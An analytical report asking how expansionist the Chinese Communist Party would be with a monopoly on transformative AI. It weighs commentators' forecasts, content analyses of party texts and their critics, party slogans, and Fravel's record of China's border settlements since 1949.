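# How expansionist would the Chinese Communist Party be if it controlled transformative AI?

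## The question and the answers given so far

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has ruled the People's Republic of China (PRC) since 1949. It controls the world's second-largest economy and a nuclear-armed military, and China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories working near the frontier of artificial intelligence. Many people who write about AI policy argue that the United States must stay ahead because of what the party would do with a commanding lead, but they less often explain what that would be. The question is whether, and why, the party would seek more territory or control over the rest of the world if it alone controlled AI powerful enough to overcome every rival.

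No government has ever controlled transformative AI, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the party's statements, its conduct so far, and the conduct of other states that once held a large lead over their rivals.

### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes economic and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. This report uses "transformative" because it describes how AI changes the balance of power once somebody has it, rather than what the AI can do.

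A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a world in which one decision-maker holds final authority and no rival can challenge it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton, which makes the two ideas easy to confuse, but it would have to choose to do so. The dispute about the CCP is largely about whether it would.

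### Five levels of expansion

The word "expansionist" covers outcomes that would differ enormously for the people who had to live under them. Five levels, in rising order of reach, keep them apart:

1. Securing the regime at home. The party uses AI to make its own rule safer and takes nothing abroad. An example would be a system in Xinjiang, in China's north-west, that picks out likely protesters before any protest starts.
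2. Taking territory already claimed. The obvious example is Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that Beijing regards as a Chinese province and that the PRC has never ruled.
3. Dominating the region. Asian states keep their independence but defer to Beijing on whatever it cares about. Japan and South Korea might, for instance, close the American bases on their soil on Beijing's instructions.
4. Controlling other states worldwide without annexing them. Beijing could veto a new government in Brazil or dictate Germany's laws on AI, while both countries kept their flags, courts and seats at the United Nations.
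5. Annexing territory beyond existing claims. The absorption of Mongolia, which the PRC recognises as an independent state, would count.

International relations scholars use "hegemony" for dominance that leaves other states formally independent, as at levels three and four. A singleton could exist at level four even if no borders had changed.

The levels are ordered by how far the Party's power would reach, which is a poor guide to how many people would die or what the Party's motive would be. An invasion of Taiwan might kill far more people than a worldwide hegemony that nobody dared to resist. A government that cared only about its own safety might conclude that no foreign laboratory could be allowed to build a competing system, and enforcing that rule everywhere would take it to level four. Much of the disagreement over whether China is expansionist comes from people having different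 levels in mind, with some thinking of Taiwan and others of a puppet government in Washington.

### How far the hypothetical is from the present

Chinese laboratories trail American ones in AI. The research institute Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those data end in December 2025, but estimates from late 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models match the scores American models reached six and a half months earlier. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag on hacking tasks, which bear most directly on military power, for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model and the strongest that anyone can download.

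These figures may understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, but American companies often use their strongest systems internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the American lead. It also separates what Chinese laboratories achieve on their own from what they gain by following American ones. One way of following is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months; distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow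 American advances at all.

Benchmarks give conflicting pictures of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In October 2026 Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where the gap had shrunk from 9% in May. The Chinese model scored 81.1 and the best model from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading Chinese model scored 47 points on a different index, 28% below the leading American model's 65. The two comparisons use different tests and different Chinese models, and neither percentage converts into months, so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on any one benchmark. The Tom's Hardware article also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United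 States tightens access to chips and American companies make distillation harder.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian observes that the belief that China is about to overtake the US has persisted despite a year of evaluations showing the opposite. She blames a habit of mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources such as electricity for usable AI.

For the party to hold a monopoly, its laboratories would have to catch up, pull far ahead, and stop others from copying them as they now copy the Americans. On current figures, an American monopoly is more likely. The question about China still matters because the answer people assume already shapes decisions about chip exports and whether American laboratories can risk slowing down.

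### What commentators expect

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the starkest forecast in 2024. In his essay series Situational Awareness, he warned that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence for "world conquest" and for total control at home. He thought the party had a clear way to compete, by building data centres and power stations faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories.

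Aschenbrenner's evidence on power is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided result, even against an opponent with nuclear weapons.

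Aschenbrenner is much less sure about the CCP's intentions, which he admits he does not know. He allows that the party might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. But he also points to its veneration of Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance, its threats against Taiwan and its pursuit of a China-centred world order. Most of these belong to level one, and the threats against Taiwan to level two. Only the pursuit of a China-centred world order points further. The rest of his case relies on the general claim that almost anyone with power would find it hard to resist using it. That claim would apply to Washington too, and he wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world.

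The Gulf War shows that military superiority can make conquest possible without leading to it. The coalition could have marched on Baghdad, but it drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, left Saddam Hussein in office and annexed nothing. It stopped there because of its war aims and the likely burden of occupying Iraq.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper, raises a narrower set of worries. Anthropic has a commercial stake here, since it competes with Chinese laboratories and the paper argues for tighter controls on the chips they need. The paper put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that the right policies could widen that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028.

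The paper's main concern is repression. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could remove the need for them. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and to Chinese exports of such tools to other autocracies. Anthropic also argues that AI could affect the military balance, because a government that controls a new model could field a new capability in hacking or drone warfare within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a system like Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and combines software flaws on its own, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Finally, whoever builds the leading systems helps set the rules for everyone's AI, and countries that run on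 cheap Chinese models and data centres would give Beijing influence over their markets.

Anthropic does not predict that the party would conquer anyone. Its paper mentions Taiwan as one of the democracies that make advanced chips. The paper comes closest to the subject when it says that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, but it does not say where the aggression might occur. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. Even in its bad scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones in 2028, so the paper never considers what the party would do with a monopoly. It supports fears about level one and about a weak form of level four, influence through infrastructure and standards. Readers who cite it as evidence for conquest are going beyond what it says, though the omission does not show that Anthropic thinks conquest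 unlikely.

Arjun Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, complains that people who give such warnings shift between separate fears. One is that China would overthrow Western governments, perhaps while taking over the world. Another is that China would win as the United States won the Cold War, by becoming so rich and admired that other countries copied its institutions. A third is that AI would make the CCP impossible to overthrow. Panickssery notes that this last fear presupposes that the United States is the aggressor, because the loss would be its ability to remove the Chinese government.

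He calls the fear that China would overthrow Western governments unfounded. He argues that China has fought only countries on its borders and has settled most of its land disputes by compromise. It has one overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. It spends 1.7% of its national income on its military, compared with 3.4% in the United States. He also cites Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, who held that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere while China does not try to convert outsiders.

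A state that fights only its neighbours can still conquer a great deal, because it acquires new neighbours as it absorbs the old ones. The claim that China has only ever fought its neighbours is also overstated, since a Ming fleet fought a kingdom in Sri Lanka in the early fifteenth century. The argument from ideology is more persuasive because it concerns motive. A government with no mission to convert foreigners has one less reason to rule them, though it may still want their resources or want to ensure that they can never threaten it. Because Panickssery leaves out Taiwan, his case mainly concerns levels four and five and has little relevance to level two.

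He raises the best counterargument himself. A European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, and would soon have been wrong. One reader of the essay went further, arguing that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world if it could do so easily, losing almost nothing and with near-certain success. The reader gives no evidence for this. But China's past restraint is least informative under those conditions, because the party has never had the chance to conquer easily and with so little loss.

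In 2025 Oscar Delaney, an AI governance researcher, assumed that dominance in AI could bring the party control of the long-run future, and asked how good that future would be. He expects people would live fairly well on average, and thinks that a party with no fear of losing power might allow more freedom in speech and daily life, though he concedes that entrenched dictatorships have rarely done so. He thinks the larger loss would be moral progress, because a few party leaders would stay closed to new ideas about whom to care for and how to live, and the future would miss most of the good that a more open society might achieve. He adds that Taiwan, with the same cultural heritage and democratic institutions, does much better in this respect, which suggests that the problem lies with the party and not with Chinese culture.

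Delaney's essay shows what is at stake if the party did take control, but leaves open whether it would. Its suggestion about security at home can be extended to foreign policy. If the party censors because it is afraid, it may also press on its neighbours out of fear, and a monopoly on transformative AI would remove much of that fear. But if the party wants deference for its own sake, a monopoly would remove the obstacle to getting it.

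Much of the remaining debate compares governments. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked why anyone should prefer one superpower's AGI to the other's. Those who preferred American AGI pointed to American courts, elections and a free press, and to the secrecy of the Chinese system. One sceptic answered that Americans were the ones who tended to believe they knew what was good for other people. Another doubted that checks and balances would survive in any country once a single group controlled a superintelligence. None of these points helps to predict whether Beijing would want to govern a distant country such as Brazil.

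### Reading intentions from a constrained state

Aschenbrenner and Panickssery both argue from what the party has done, but a weak state's behavior may not reveal its ambitions. Scholars call a state that is broadly content with existing borders and rules a status quo power, and one that seeks to change them a revisionist power. A patient revisionist power can look like a status quo power for decades, because weak states of both kinds avoid wars they would lose, trade with stronger countries and talk of peace.

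China's leaders' ambitions are especially hard to infer from their past restraint because restraint has benefited the country so much. Since the late 1970s, China has grown rich by trading with the states it would have had to fight in order to expand. Its leaders would therefore have had good reason to keep the peace whether or not they wanted a world empire.

A little probability makes the point exact. Evidence should change a belief only so far as it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. In symbols, with "little" and "much" for the two possible appetites:

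odds(little : much) after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | little) ÷ P(evidence | much)

A long record of restraint can be weaker evidence of modest aims than a single compromise by a China that could have imposed its terms. Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to have modest or ambitious aims. If a weak China would avoid distant wars for decades with probability 0.95 under modest aims and 0.90 under ambitious ones, that record raises the observer's probability of modest aims from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose instead that China compromises in a dispute where it could easily have imposed its terms. If it would do that with probability 0.9 under modest aims and 0.3 under ambitious ones, the probability of modest aims rises from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but the compromise is stronger evidence whenever China's aims would affect its choice in the dispute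 much more than they would affect whether it avoided distant wars while weak.

The most useful tests of China's aims are disputes in which it is already stronger than the other country. Against a small neighbour with no powerful ally, China has little reason to fear defeat, so the terms it accepts are better evidence of what it wants. If its demands in the same dispute grew as its navy grew, weakness had probably been limiting them. If they stayed the same while its power multiplied, China may want no more than it already claims. Leaving something alone is evidence of a state's limited aims only when the state could have taken it and had some use for it.

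The party's statements of its aims can also help tell the two kinds of state apart. Its instructions to its own officials are better evidence than its promises of peace to foreign audiences, because either kind of state could easily promise peace, but instructions have to be accurate enough for officials to act on. Another check is to look at other states that went from weak to dominant, and see how often those that were restrained when weak stayed restrained afterward.

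None of this settles the question, for two reasons. First, China can be stronger than one neighbour without being stronger than everyone. When it bargains with a small state, it still has to consider the United States, India and its export markets, so even its conduct towards weak states reflects outside restraint. Second, power may change a leadership's aims as well as reveal them. Leaders who truly want little today could want more once they can get it, or could be replaced by successors who do. Past conduct would then be a poor guide to what China would do, even if it accurately reflected the leadership's intentions at the time.

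### Four questions for each case

Historical comparisons easily turn into a collection of favourite examples, with the Mongols on one side and the treasure fleets of the Ming dynasty on the other. Asking the same things of each case makes selective use harder:

- What lead did the power have? A state that was merely the largest among several says less about a monopoly than one whose neighbours could not resist it.
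- What did it take? The answer should give the level of expansion, since tribute, military bases and annexed provinces are different things.
- What did it leave alone? Only what lay within its reach, and was worth having, counts.
- What restrained it? Candidates include rival powers, the cost of fighting and occupation, opposition at home, the rewards of trade, and a simple lack of interest.

The last of these matters most for a forecast. Two powers may have stopped at the same river, one because a rival army held the far bank and the other because it wanted nothing there. Transformative AI could remove the obstacle that stopped the first power, but it would not by itself make the second want to expand.

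## What the party says it wants

The Chinese Communist Party constantly describes its aims in newspapers, schoolbooks, white papers and speeches. Much of this is propaganda, but the party also uses it to tell its roughly 100 million members what to think and do, so it must have some connection to policy. Scholars who have read thousands of these texts disagree about what they show. Some conclude that the party is preoccupied with staying in power and with a fixed list of territories, which would mean levels one and two. Others conclude that it has a long-term plan to displace the United States, which would mean level three or four.

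### Counting the party's words

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) make the most detailed case for limited aims in *What Does China Want?*, an article in the journal *International Security*. They argue against the view, which they think dominates Washington, that China's aims are broader. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, has written that if China subdued Taiwan, it could turn next to the Philippines or Vietnam. The political scientist Stephen Walt thinks China would like regional hegemony in Asia. Rush Doshi, who helped design the Biden administration's China policy, thinks it wants to replace the United States as world leader.

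The three authors drew on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012. Their main sources were speeches by Xi and other senior officials, the People's Daily (the newspaper of the party's Central Committee), and Qiushi (the magazine in which the party explains its latest policies). They used software to track how the language changed over time, and focused on three expressions: "struggle", "the rise of the East and the decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

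Party writers overwhelmingly apply the confrontational-sounding word "struggle" to domestic problems such as corruption, poverty and bad administration, according to a reader's review on the Sinica Podcast's page that describes the findings of authors interviewed on the show. The word is also used about foreign relations. The East is Read's *How should Beijing shape domestic discourse on the U.S* describes a Chinese commentator who wanted the country to struggle actively against American containment. Only uses like his bear on foreign policy, and they are no milder because the word appears more often in articles about domestic problems.

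Xi has used the line about East and West since 2021. *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a shorter Foreign Affairs essay by the same authors, reports that it appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles and that Xi often follows it with an assurance that China does not intend to change or replace the United States. When he used the line in a 2023 internal speech, he praised China's domestic policies as a model of rapid growth but said that other countries could not import the model. Because he was speaking to officials, the speech is better evidence of what the party wants than a promise to foreigners.

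The paper also finds that cooperation was the dominant theme in the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. It covers 290 speeches from 2012 to 2025 by Xi and two of his senior diplomats, Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, read in both Chinese and English, and finds no expression of a desire to become a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone. Xi did not call for global leadership even in his 2021 speech for the party's centenary, an occasion suited to grand claims.

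They conclude that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". The aims are unambiguous because the party keeps naming borders, sovereignty and foreign trade as its concerns. They are enduring because almost all of them date back at least to the nineteenth century, under the Qing dynasty, long before communist rule or Xi. They are limited because the party has not added to the list, even as China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

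The claim about limits matters most for a forecast, because many theories of international relations predict that a state's aims expand with its power. If China's stated aims stayed the same while its economy grew fourteenfold, that is some evidence against those theories. The evidence would be stronger if that growth had taken China past the United States.

### Four letters in reply

In summer 2026, International Security published *Correspondence* (2026), by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, which contains four letters about the article and its authors' reply. Doshi wrote one letter, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall wrote another together, and Jamie Gruffydd-Jones of the University of Kent and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University each wrote one.

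Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomed Kang et al.'s challenge to the conventional view but objected that their data show only what China says it wants. Kang et al. had already conceded in their article that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty, but argued that the statements at least show what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government need not believe what it teaches its people.

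Gruffydd-Jones is right, and the difference between audiences further complicates the defence. The party's propaganda officials write different accounts for readers at home and abroad, as FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011) explained the year before Xi took power. The domestic account is less friendly. In January 2026 Xi spoke to the leaders of South Korea, Canada and Ireland about partnership and mutual benefit. The Jamestown Foundation's *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach* looked at almost 40 People's Daily articles from the same weeks and found a starkly different treatment of the United States and its allies. Carothers (2024), in *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*, analysed 1,776 of the newspaper's editorials about America and describes state media as increasingly critical since about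 2018. If domestic texts are the sincere ones, the party is more hostile to the United States than its diplomats suggest. That hostility need not reflect a wish to expand, though, since a party that expected an American attack would also write angry editorials.

Ghiselli and Hall object in their letter that counting how often a term appears can miss crucial evidence, because Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms. For example, China's May 2025 national security white paper, quoted in Scobell and He's *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (2026), complains that "some countries" have waged tariff, trade, technology and public opinion wars against China, plainly meaning the United States. A search for "the United States" would miss this complaint and select speeches in which Xi names the country, which tend to be more polite. The finding that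 cooperation dominates 176 speeches may therefore partly reflect how the speeches were selected. The close reading of 290 speeches is less exposed to this problem, since a reader can recognise a euphemism.

Ghiselli (2026) also doubts that fixed goals would be reassuring. He argues that even if China's goals haven't changed, its forces now act more often and accept more risk, and that the article neglects their clashes with neighbours. The party may have the same aims as before and be enforcing old claims harder because it can. In that case, more power would make level two more likely and have less effect on the levels above it.

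According to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, Doshi said the paper cherry-picked evidence and treated an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The party's silence about hegemony is evidence against ambition only if an ambitious party would have spoken about it. Such a party would have good reason not to announce its plans, since doing so would unite other countries against it, but it would still have to tell its own officials what to do. The same article also asks what evidence would persuade Doshi's side that China does not want to dominate. A party that arms itself may be planning a war or trying to deter one, so counting every new ship as proof of ambition does not test whether the party is ambitious.

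### Doshi's reading of the same party

Doshi thinks some party texts deserve far more weight than others, and in *The Long Game* (2021) he ranks them by authority. He relies on leaders' selected works, their speeches to foreign policy conferences and meetings of ambassadors, Central Committee documents, and officials' memoirs, and gives less weight to newspaper commentary. Many of the texts he relies on were instructions to the people who had to carry out the policy. He also checks whether China's military, economic and diplomatic conduct changed when the instructions did.

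In his account, the party has wanted to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War and has adjusted its methods as its estimate of American power changed. After the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, it kept a low profile and tried to blunt American influence over China. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began building its own influence in Asia. After Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election in 2016, it concluded that the West was in decline and extended the effort to the rest of the world.

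This makes the line about East and West a useful test of the two readings. Critics read it as a statement of ambition. Kang and colleagues say Xi is describing a rise in China's relative power, mainly to justify strengthening the state at home. They are probably right that the sentence is descriptive, but that does not refute Doshi. If the party's strategy depends on its estimate of American power, we should expect a plain statement that America is declining before a bolder strategy. But Doshi still has to show that the party adopted bigger aims after making the new estimate, because a government that merely felt safer pursuing its old aims would have said the same thing.

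If Doshi is right, the party expands its efforts whenever it judges that resistance has weakened, and sole control of transformative AI would weaken resistance more than anything it had ever seen. If Kang and his co-authors are right, the party would use the same advantage to settle claims it set out long ago.

Doshi also disputes that China's claims stay the same when others accommodate them. *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* quotes his charge that China has repeatedly gone back on concessions or answered accommodation with "more expansive claims". Speeches cannot settle this point, which requires comparing what China demanded in each dispute before and after it became stronger.

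### What the slogans commit the party to

Beijing uses the term "core interests" for matters on which it will not compromise. The government defined them in a white paper in September 2011, before Xi took office, as political stability and party rule, sovereignty and territorial integrity, and economic and social development. The territorial part is fairly specific and covers Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Wang Yi called Taiwan the "core of core issues" in 2024. The other interests have no geographic limit. Chinese companies and citizens are now all over the world, so "development" can refer to a mine or a port on any continent.

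The aim of preserving party rule is even more open-ended. In the 2025 white paper, the government called political security, meaning the party's authority, the core of national security. Scobell and He take this as proof that Beijing is focused on domestic matters. They say its leaders fear their own people most, but also believe that the United States wants to break up China and end party rule. They think the party has no blueprint for world domination and mostly reacts to what it sees as American attacks. But a government that believes a foreign power wants to end its rule also has a motive to disarm that power if it ever can. The aim of staying in power could therefore lead to level four even if the party had no wish to rule foreigners.

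Xi uses "national rejuvenation" to mean recovering the wealth and standing that China lost to foreign powers in the nineteenth century. Party writers describe three steps, which a 2017 People's Daily article cited in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (Stevens 2025) calls "standing up", "getting rich" and "getting stronger". The deadline for rejuvenation is 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Xi told the party congress in 2017 that by the middle of the century China should have a world-class military and be a global leader in national strength and international influence.

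That goal is in some tension with the claim that the party hardly mentions global leadership. But the Chinese word that official translators rendered as "leader" means being out in front, as in a race, and a country can be in front without giving orders to the rest. The goal commits the party to making China at least as strong as any other country. It also commits the party to unification with Taiwan, which Xi has described as a requirement of rejuvenation. The party does not claim all the land the Qing empire held at its height, which was 13 million square kilometres, compared with 9.42 million for China today by the count of Kang and his co-authors. The party could have used rejuvenation as a slogan for level five, but it has not, which suggests it did not want one.

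Xi's slogan for the world is a "community with a shared future for mankind". His predecessor Hu Jintao used it in 2012, and the party wrote it into the state constitution in 2018. At the United Nations in Geneva in 2017, Xi described it in terms of lasting peace, common security, shared prosperity, openness and a clean environment, goals that few governments could object to. In *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order*, Kallio (2026) contrasts this rhetoric of a shared world with China's reception in the West, where people see the country as a rival or an adversary.

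The slogan doesn't specify a territory or a rule for settling disputes among the community's members. Xi's Global Governance Initiative of September 2025 favours keeping the UN-based system, in which China holds a veto. The Norwegian Intelligence Service (2026) thinks Beijing regards a multipolar order, with several centres of power, as inevitable and desirable, and is working to become an arbiter in it. An arbiter among equals has modest powers, but one that nobody could defy would be running a singleton, a world order with a single top decision-maker. It could still describe its decisions, such as a worldwide ban on rival AI laboratories, as common security.

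### Whether repetition binds

Beijing teaches its peaceful aims in primary schools, party training and the evening news. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a commentary on the article, argues that teaching the message so widely constrains the party, because it shapes what citizens expect and makes openly contradicting the message more politically damaging. The commentary also objects to analysts who take Beijing's threats as sincere and its reassurances as lies, when both come from the same officials.

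The objection about double standards is fair. The argument about constraint is weaker, because expanding powers have often described their aims as defence or liberation. One reader of the Pekingnology piece pointed out that Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union, Napoleonic France and imperial Japan mostly did so before becoming hegemons. Japan called its wartime empire a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from Western imperialism. In 1943 it gathered Asian leaders in Tokyo to endorse a declaration of respect for one another's sovereignty, while its army occupied much of the region. The reader suspected that Beijing's official language would be much the same whether or not it sought hegemony. If so, that language is very weak evidence of its aims.

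The party's stated aims should change the estimate slightly, because some conquerors do say in advance what they want. Hitler wrote in the 1920s that Germany needed land in the east. Nothing in the evidence that Kang and his co-authors assembled resembles that, which makes it less likely that the party holds a creed of racial or ideological conquest.

The party has said so often that China is peaceful that it could not openly declare an empire, but it could still take any action that it can present as self-defence. Mao's rule that China will not attack unless someone attacks it first was still in the defence white paper of 2019, but the party decides what counts as an attack. It described its invasion of Vietnam in 1979 as a counter-attack in self-defence. The public is ready for such arguments. In a 2024 Tsinghua University survey that Scobell and He report, 87.5% of Chinese respondents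 thought the United States aimed to contain China's development, and almost half thought it was trying to subvert China's political system. Citizens who have learned that China is peaceful and that America is besieging it might see no contradiction if their government crippled American power.

### Statements made without a monopoly

Chinese leaders have changed their reassurances as the country has grown. Mastro (2018) traces them from Jiang Zemin's "mutual trust" in the 1990s, through Hu's "peaceful development", to Xi's statement in 2017 that China "lacks the gene" for seeking hegemony. She thinks they are true in the sense that Beijing does not want to take Washington's place at the top. But all three men led a country weaker than the United States. The Wilson Quarterly's *What Does China Want?*, written before Xi took power, linked China's defensive behaviour to its sense of recovering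 from backwardness and its frustration at being the weaker power. Neither condition would apply to a party with a monopoly on transformative AI.

The party's stated preference for a multipolar world is the clearest example of a position that doesn't reveal its ultimate aims. A weaker state gains from rules and institutions that restrain the strongest one, so it will praise them whatever it ultimately wants. If the party had a monopoly on transformative AI, China would be the strongest state and the rules would restrain it. The party could then keep its word only by sharing the technology or accepting limits that nobody could impose on it, and none of its slogans promises either.

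The party's statements about Taiwan are more likely to hold if it gains a monopoly on transformative AI. It has demanded unification both when weak and when strong, even though this damaged its relations with Washington, and a monopoly would remove the main obstacle to getting it. Its statements about preserving party rule are also more likely to hold. The texts give much less guidance on whether it would try to dominate Asia or control distant governments, since a party that had never considered these aims and one that had judged them out of reach would both have written little about them. Border treaties are more revealing than speeches here, because the party sometimes had to give up land it claimed to sign them.

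## China's borders and wars since 1949

When the Communists took power in 1949, they inherited one of the world's longest land borders, much of it vaguely defined and unmarked on the ground. China had lost almost 2 million square kilometres through treaties that foreign powers forced on the Qing dynasty, and its neighbours feared that the new government would try to take this land back.

The PRC has offered to compromise in most of its territorial disputes. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the first systematic study of these disputes in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005). He counted 23 with other governments since 1949, of which China had settled 17 by 2005. It had also offered substantial compromises in 17, though not all the same ones, and had usually accepted less than half of the contested land. Britain and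 Portugal agreed to hand over Hong Kong and Macao without any Chinese concession on territory, while China offered to divide the land it disputed with India and Bhutan but never reached a settlement with either.

A companion article, Fravel's *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008), finds that China used force in six of the 23 disputes, on 16 occasions, and seized less than 3% of the land it contested. In his book based on this research, *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), Fravel concludes that China has compromised more and fought less than many analysts expected.

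China's willingness to compromise varied greatly with the location of the disputed territory. It offered a compromise in all 16 disputes on its land frontiers, but in only one of four over offshore islands and in none of the three over Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which it regards as part of the Chinese heartland.

### What China accepted

Fravel gives the size of the disputed area for 13 of the 14 land frontier disputes that China settled.

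| Neighbour | Main agreements | Disputed area (km²) | What China received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burma | 1960 | 1,909 | 18% |
| Nepal | 1960–61 | 2,476 | 6%, and half of Mount Everest |
| North Korea | 1962 | 1,165 | 40% of a crater lake; North Korea held the remaining land |
| Mongolia | 1962 | 16,808 | 29% |
| Pakistan | 1963 | 8,806 | 60%, but China transferred 1,942 km² to Pakistan |
| Afghanistan | 1963 | about 7,381 | nothing |
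| Soviet Union (eastern sector) | 1991 | about 1,000 | 52% of the river islands |
| Laos | 1991 | 18 | 50% |
| Kazakhstan | 1994–98 | 2,420 | about 22% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1996–99 | 3,656 | about 32% |
| Vietnam | 1999 | 227 | 50% |
| Tajikistan | 1999–2002 | 28,430 | 4% of the Pamirs; half of the other sectors |
| Russia (two river islands) | 2004 | 408 | 50% |

Excluding North Korea, where the shares are unclear, these settlements covered about 73,500 square kilometres, of which China received about a fifth. Tajikistan accounts for more than a third of that area, and without it China's share rises to about 29%.

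The settlement with Tajikistan shows how such a figure can mislead. Since the late nineteenth century, Chinese governments had claimed about 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains, equal in area to a fifth of present-day Tajikistan. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the land passed to Tajikistan, a poor new country that soon fell into civil war. Talks stalled during the fighting and resumed in 1997. In 1999 the two countries agreed to divide a smaller disputed sector evenly, and in 2002 China accepted 1,000 square kilometres of the Pamirs and dropped its claim to the rest.

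By Fravel's measure this was a very large concession. But the Russian news agency Interfax reported the 2002 deal as a transfer of Tajik territory to China, which was also accurate. China gave up a claim to land it did not control and gained land it had not held before. A government that starts with an enormous claim can seem generous while still gaining land, so the percentages reflect the size of China's original claim as much as the size of its concession.

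Even so, the outcome is evidence that China's aims were limited. Tajikistan could not have defended the Pamirs against China, and a government determined to expand would have had few better opportunities. The main outside restraint was Russia, which kept troops in Tajikistan and regarded Central Asia as its own sphere of influence. If China had wanted all 28,000 square kilometres, it might have worried about Russia's reaction, but it could easily have maintained its claim and waited for Russia to weaken further.

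China kept almost the same terms for dividing the river islands on the Soviet border even as it grew stronger. In 1964 Chinese and Soviet negotiators reached a consensus on how to divide those in the Amur and Ussuri, but they never signed it. That July Mao had told visiting Japanese communists that China had yet to settle its account for land lost to the tsars. He soon explained that he had only been "firing empty cannons", but the Soviet leaders took the original remark seriously, and the talks did not resume. In 1991, when China was far stronger and the Soviet Union was in crisis, the two countries signed a treaty almost identical to the 1964 draft.

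China has not made larger claims on its settled land borders, which counts against Doshi's charge that it answers accommodation with such claims. Fravel found that China had not fought any neighbour over contested land after settling with it, apart from clashes on the Burmese border during the Cultural Revolution that involved communist insurgents. He also found that China had made almost all its territorial claims between 1949 and 1951. The exception is the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claimed later.

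### Why leaders gave up land

Fravel argues that leaders made these concessions in return for neighbours' help against rebellions, not out of goodwill. A government with a territorial dispute can fight, concede or wait. Waiting usually has the fewest drawbacks, because wars are risky and giving away land is unpopular, but an unresolved claim harms relations with the neighbour. That matters little in quiet times and a great deal when there is a rebellion near the border, because the neighbour can shelter the rebels or help to crush them.

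China was unusually exposed to this problem. Ethnic minorities made up less than a tenth of its population but lived on about 60% of its territory, mostly along the land borders, and many had closer ties to people across the border than to Beijing. The state had little presence in these areas. In 1962, for example, China had eight posts and 110 soldiers guarding Xinjiang's border with the Soviet Union.

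The timing of the concessions fits the theory well. China put off Nepal's request for border talks in 1956, and its talks with Burma stalled in early 1957 because it would not meet Burmese demands. Then a revolt against Chinese rule in Tibet reached its height in 1959, with perhaps more than 50,000 rebels. Within months the party's leaders decided to seek compromises with Burma, Nepal and India. In January 1960 China accepted many of the Burmese demands it had rejected three years earlier. It also obtained permission for limited military operations against Tibetan rebels in Nepal and Chinese Nationalist troops in Burma.

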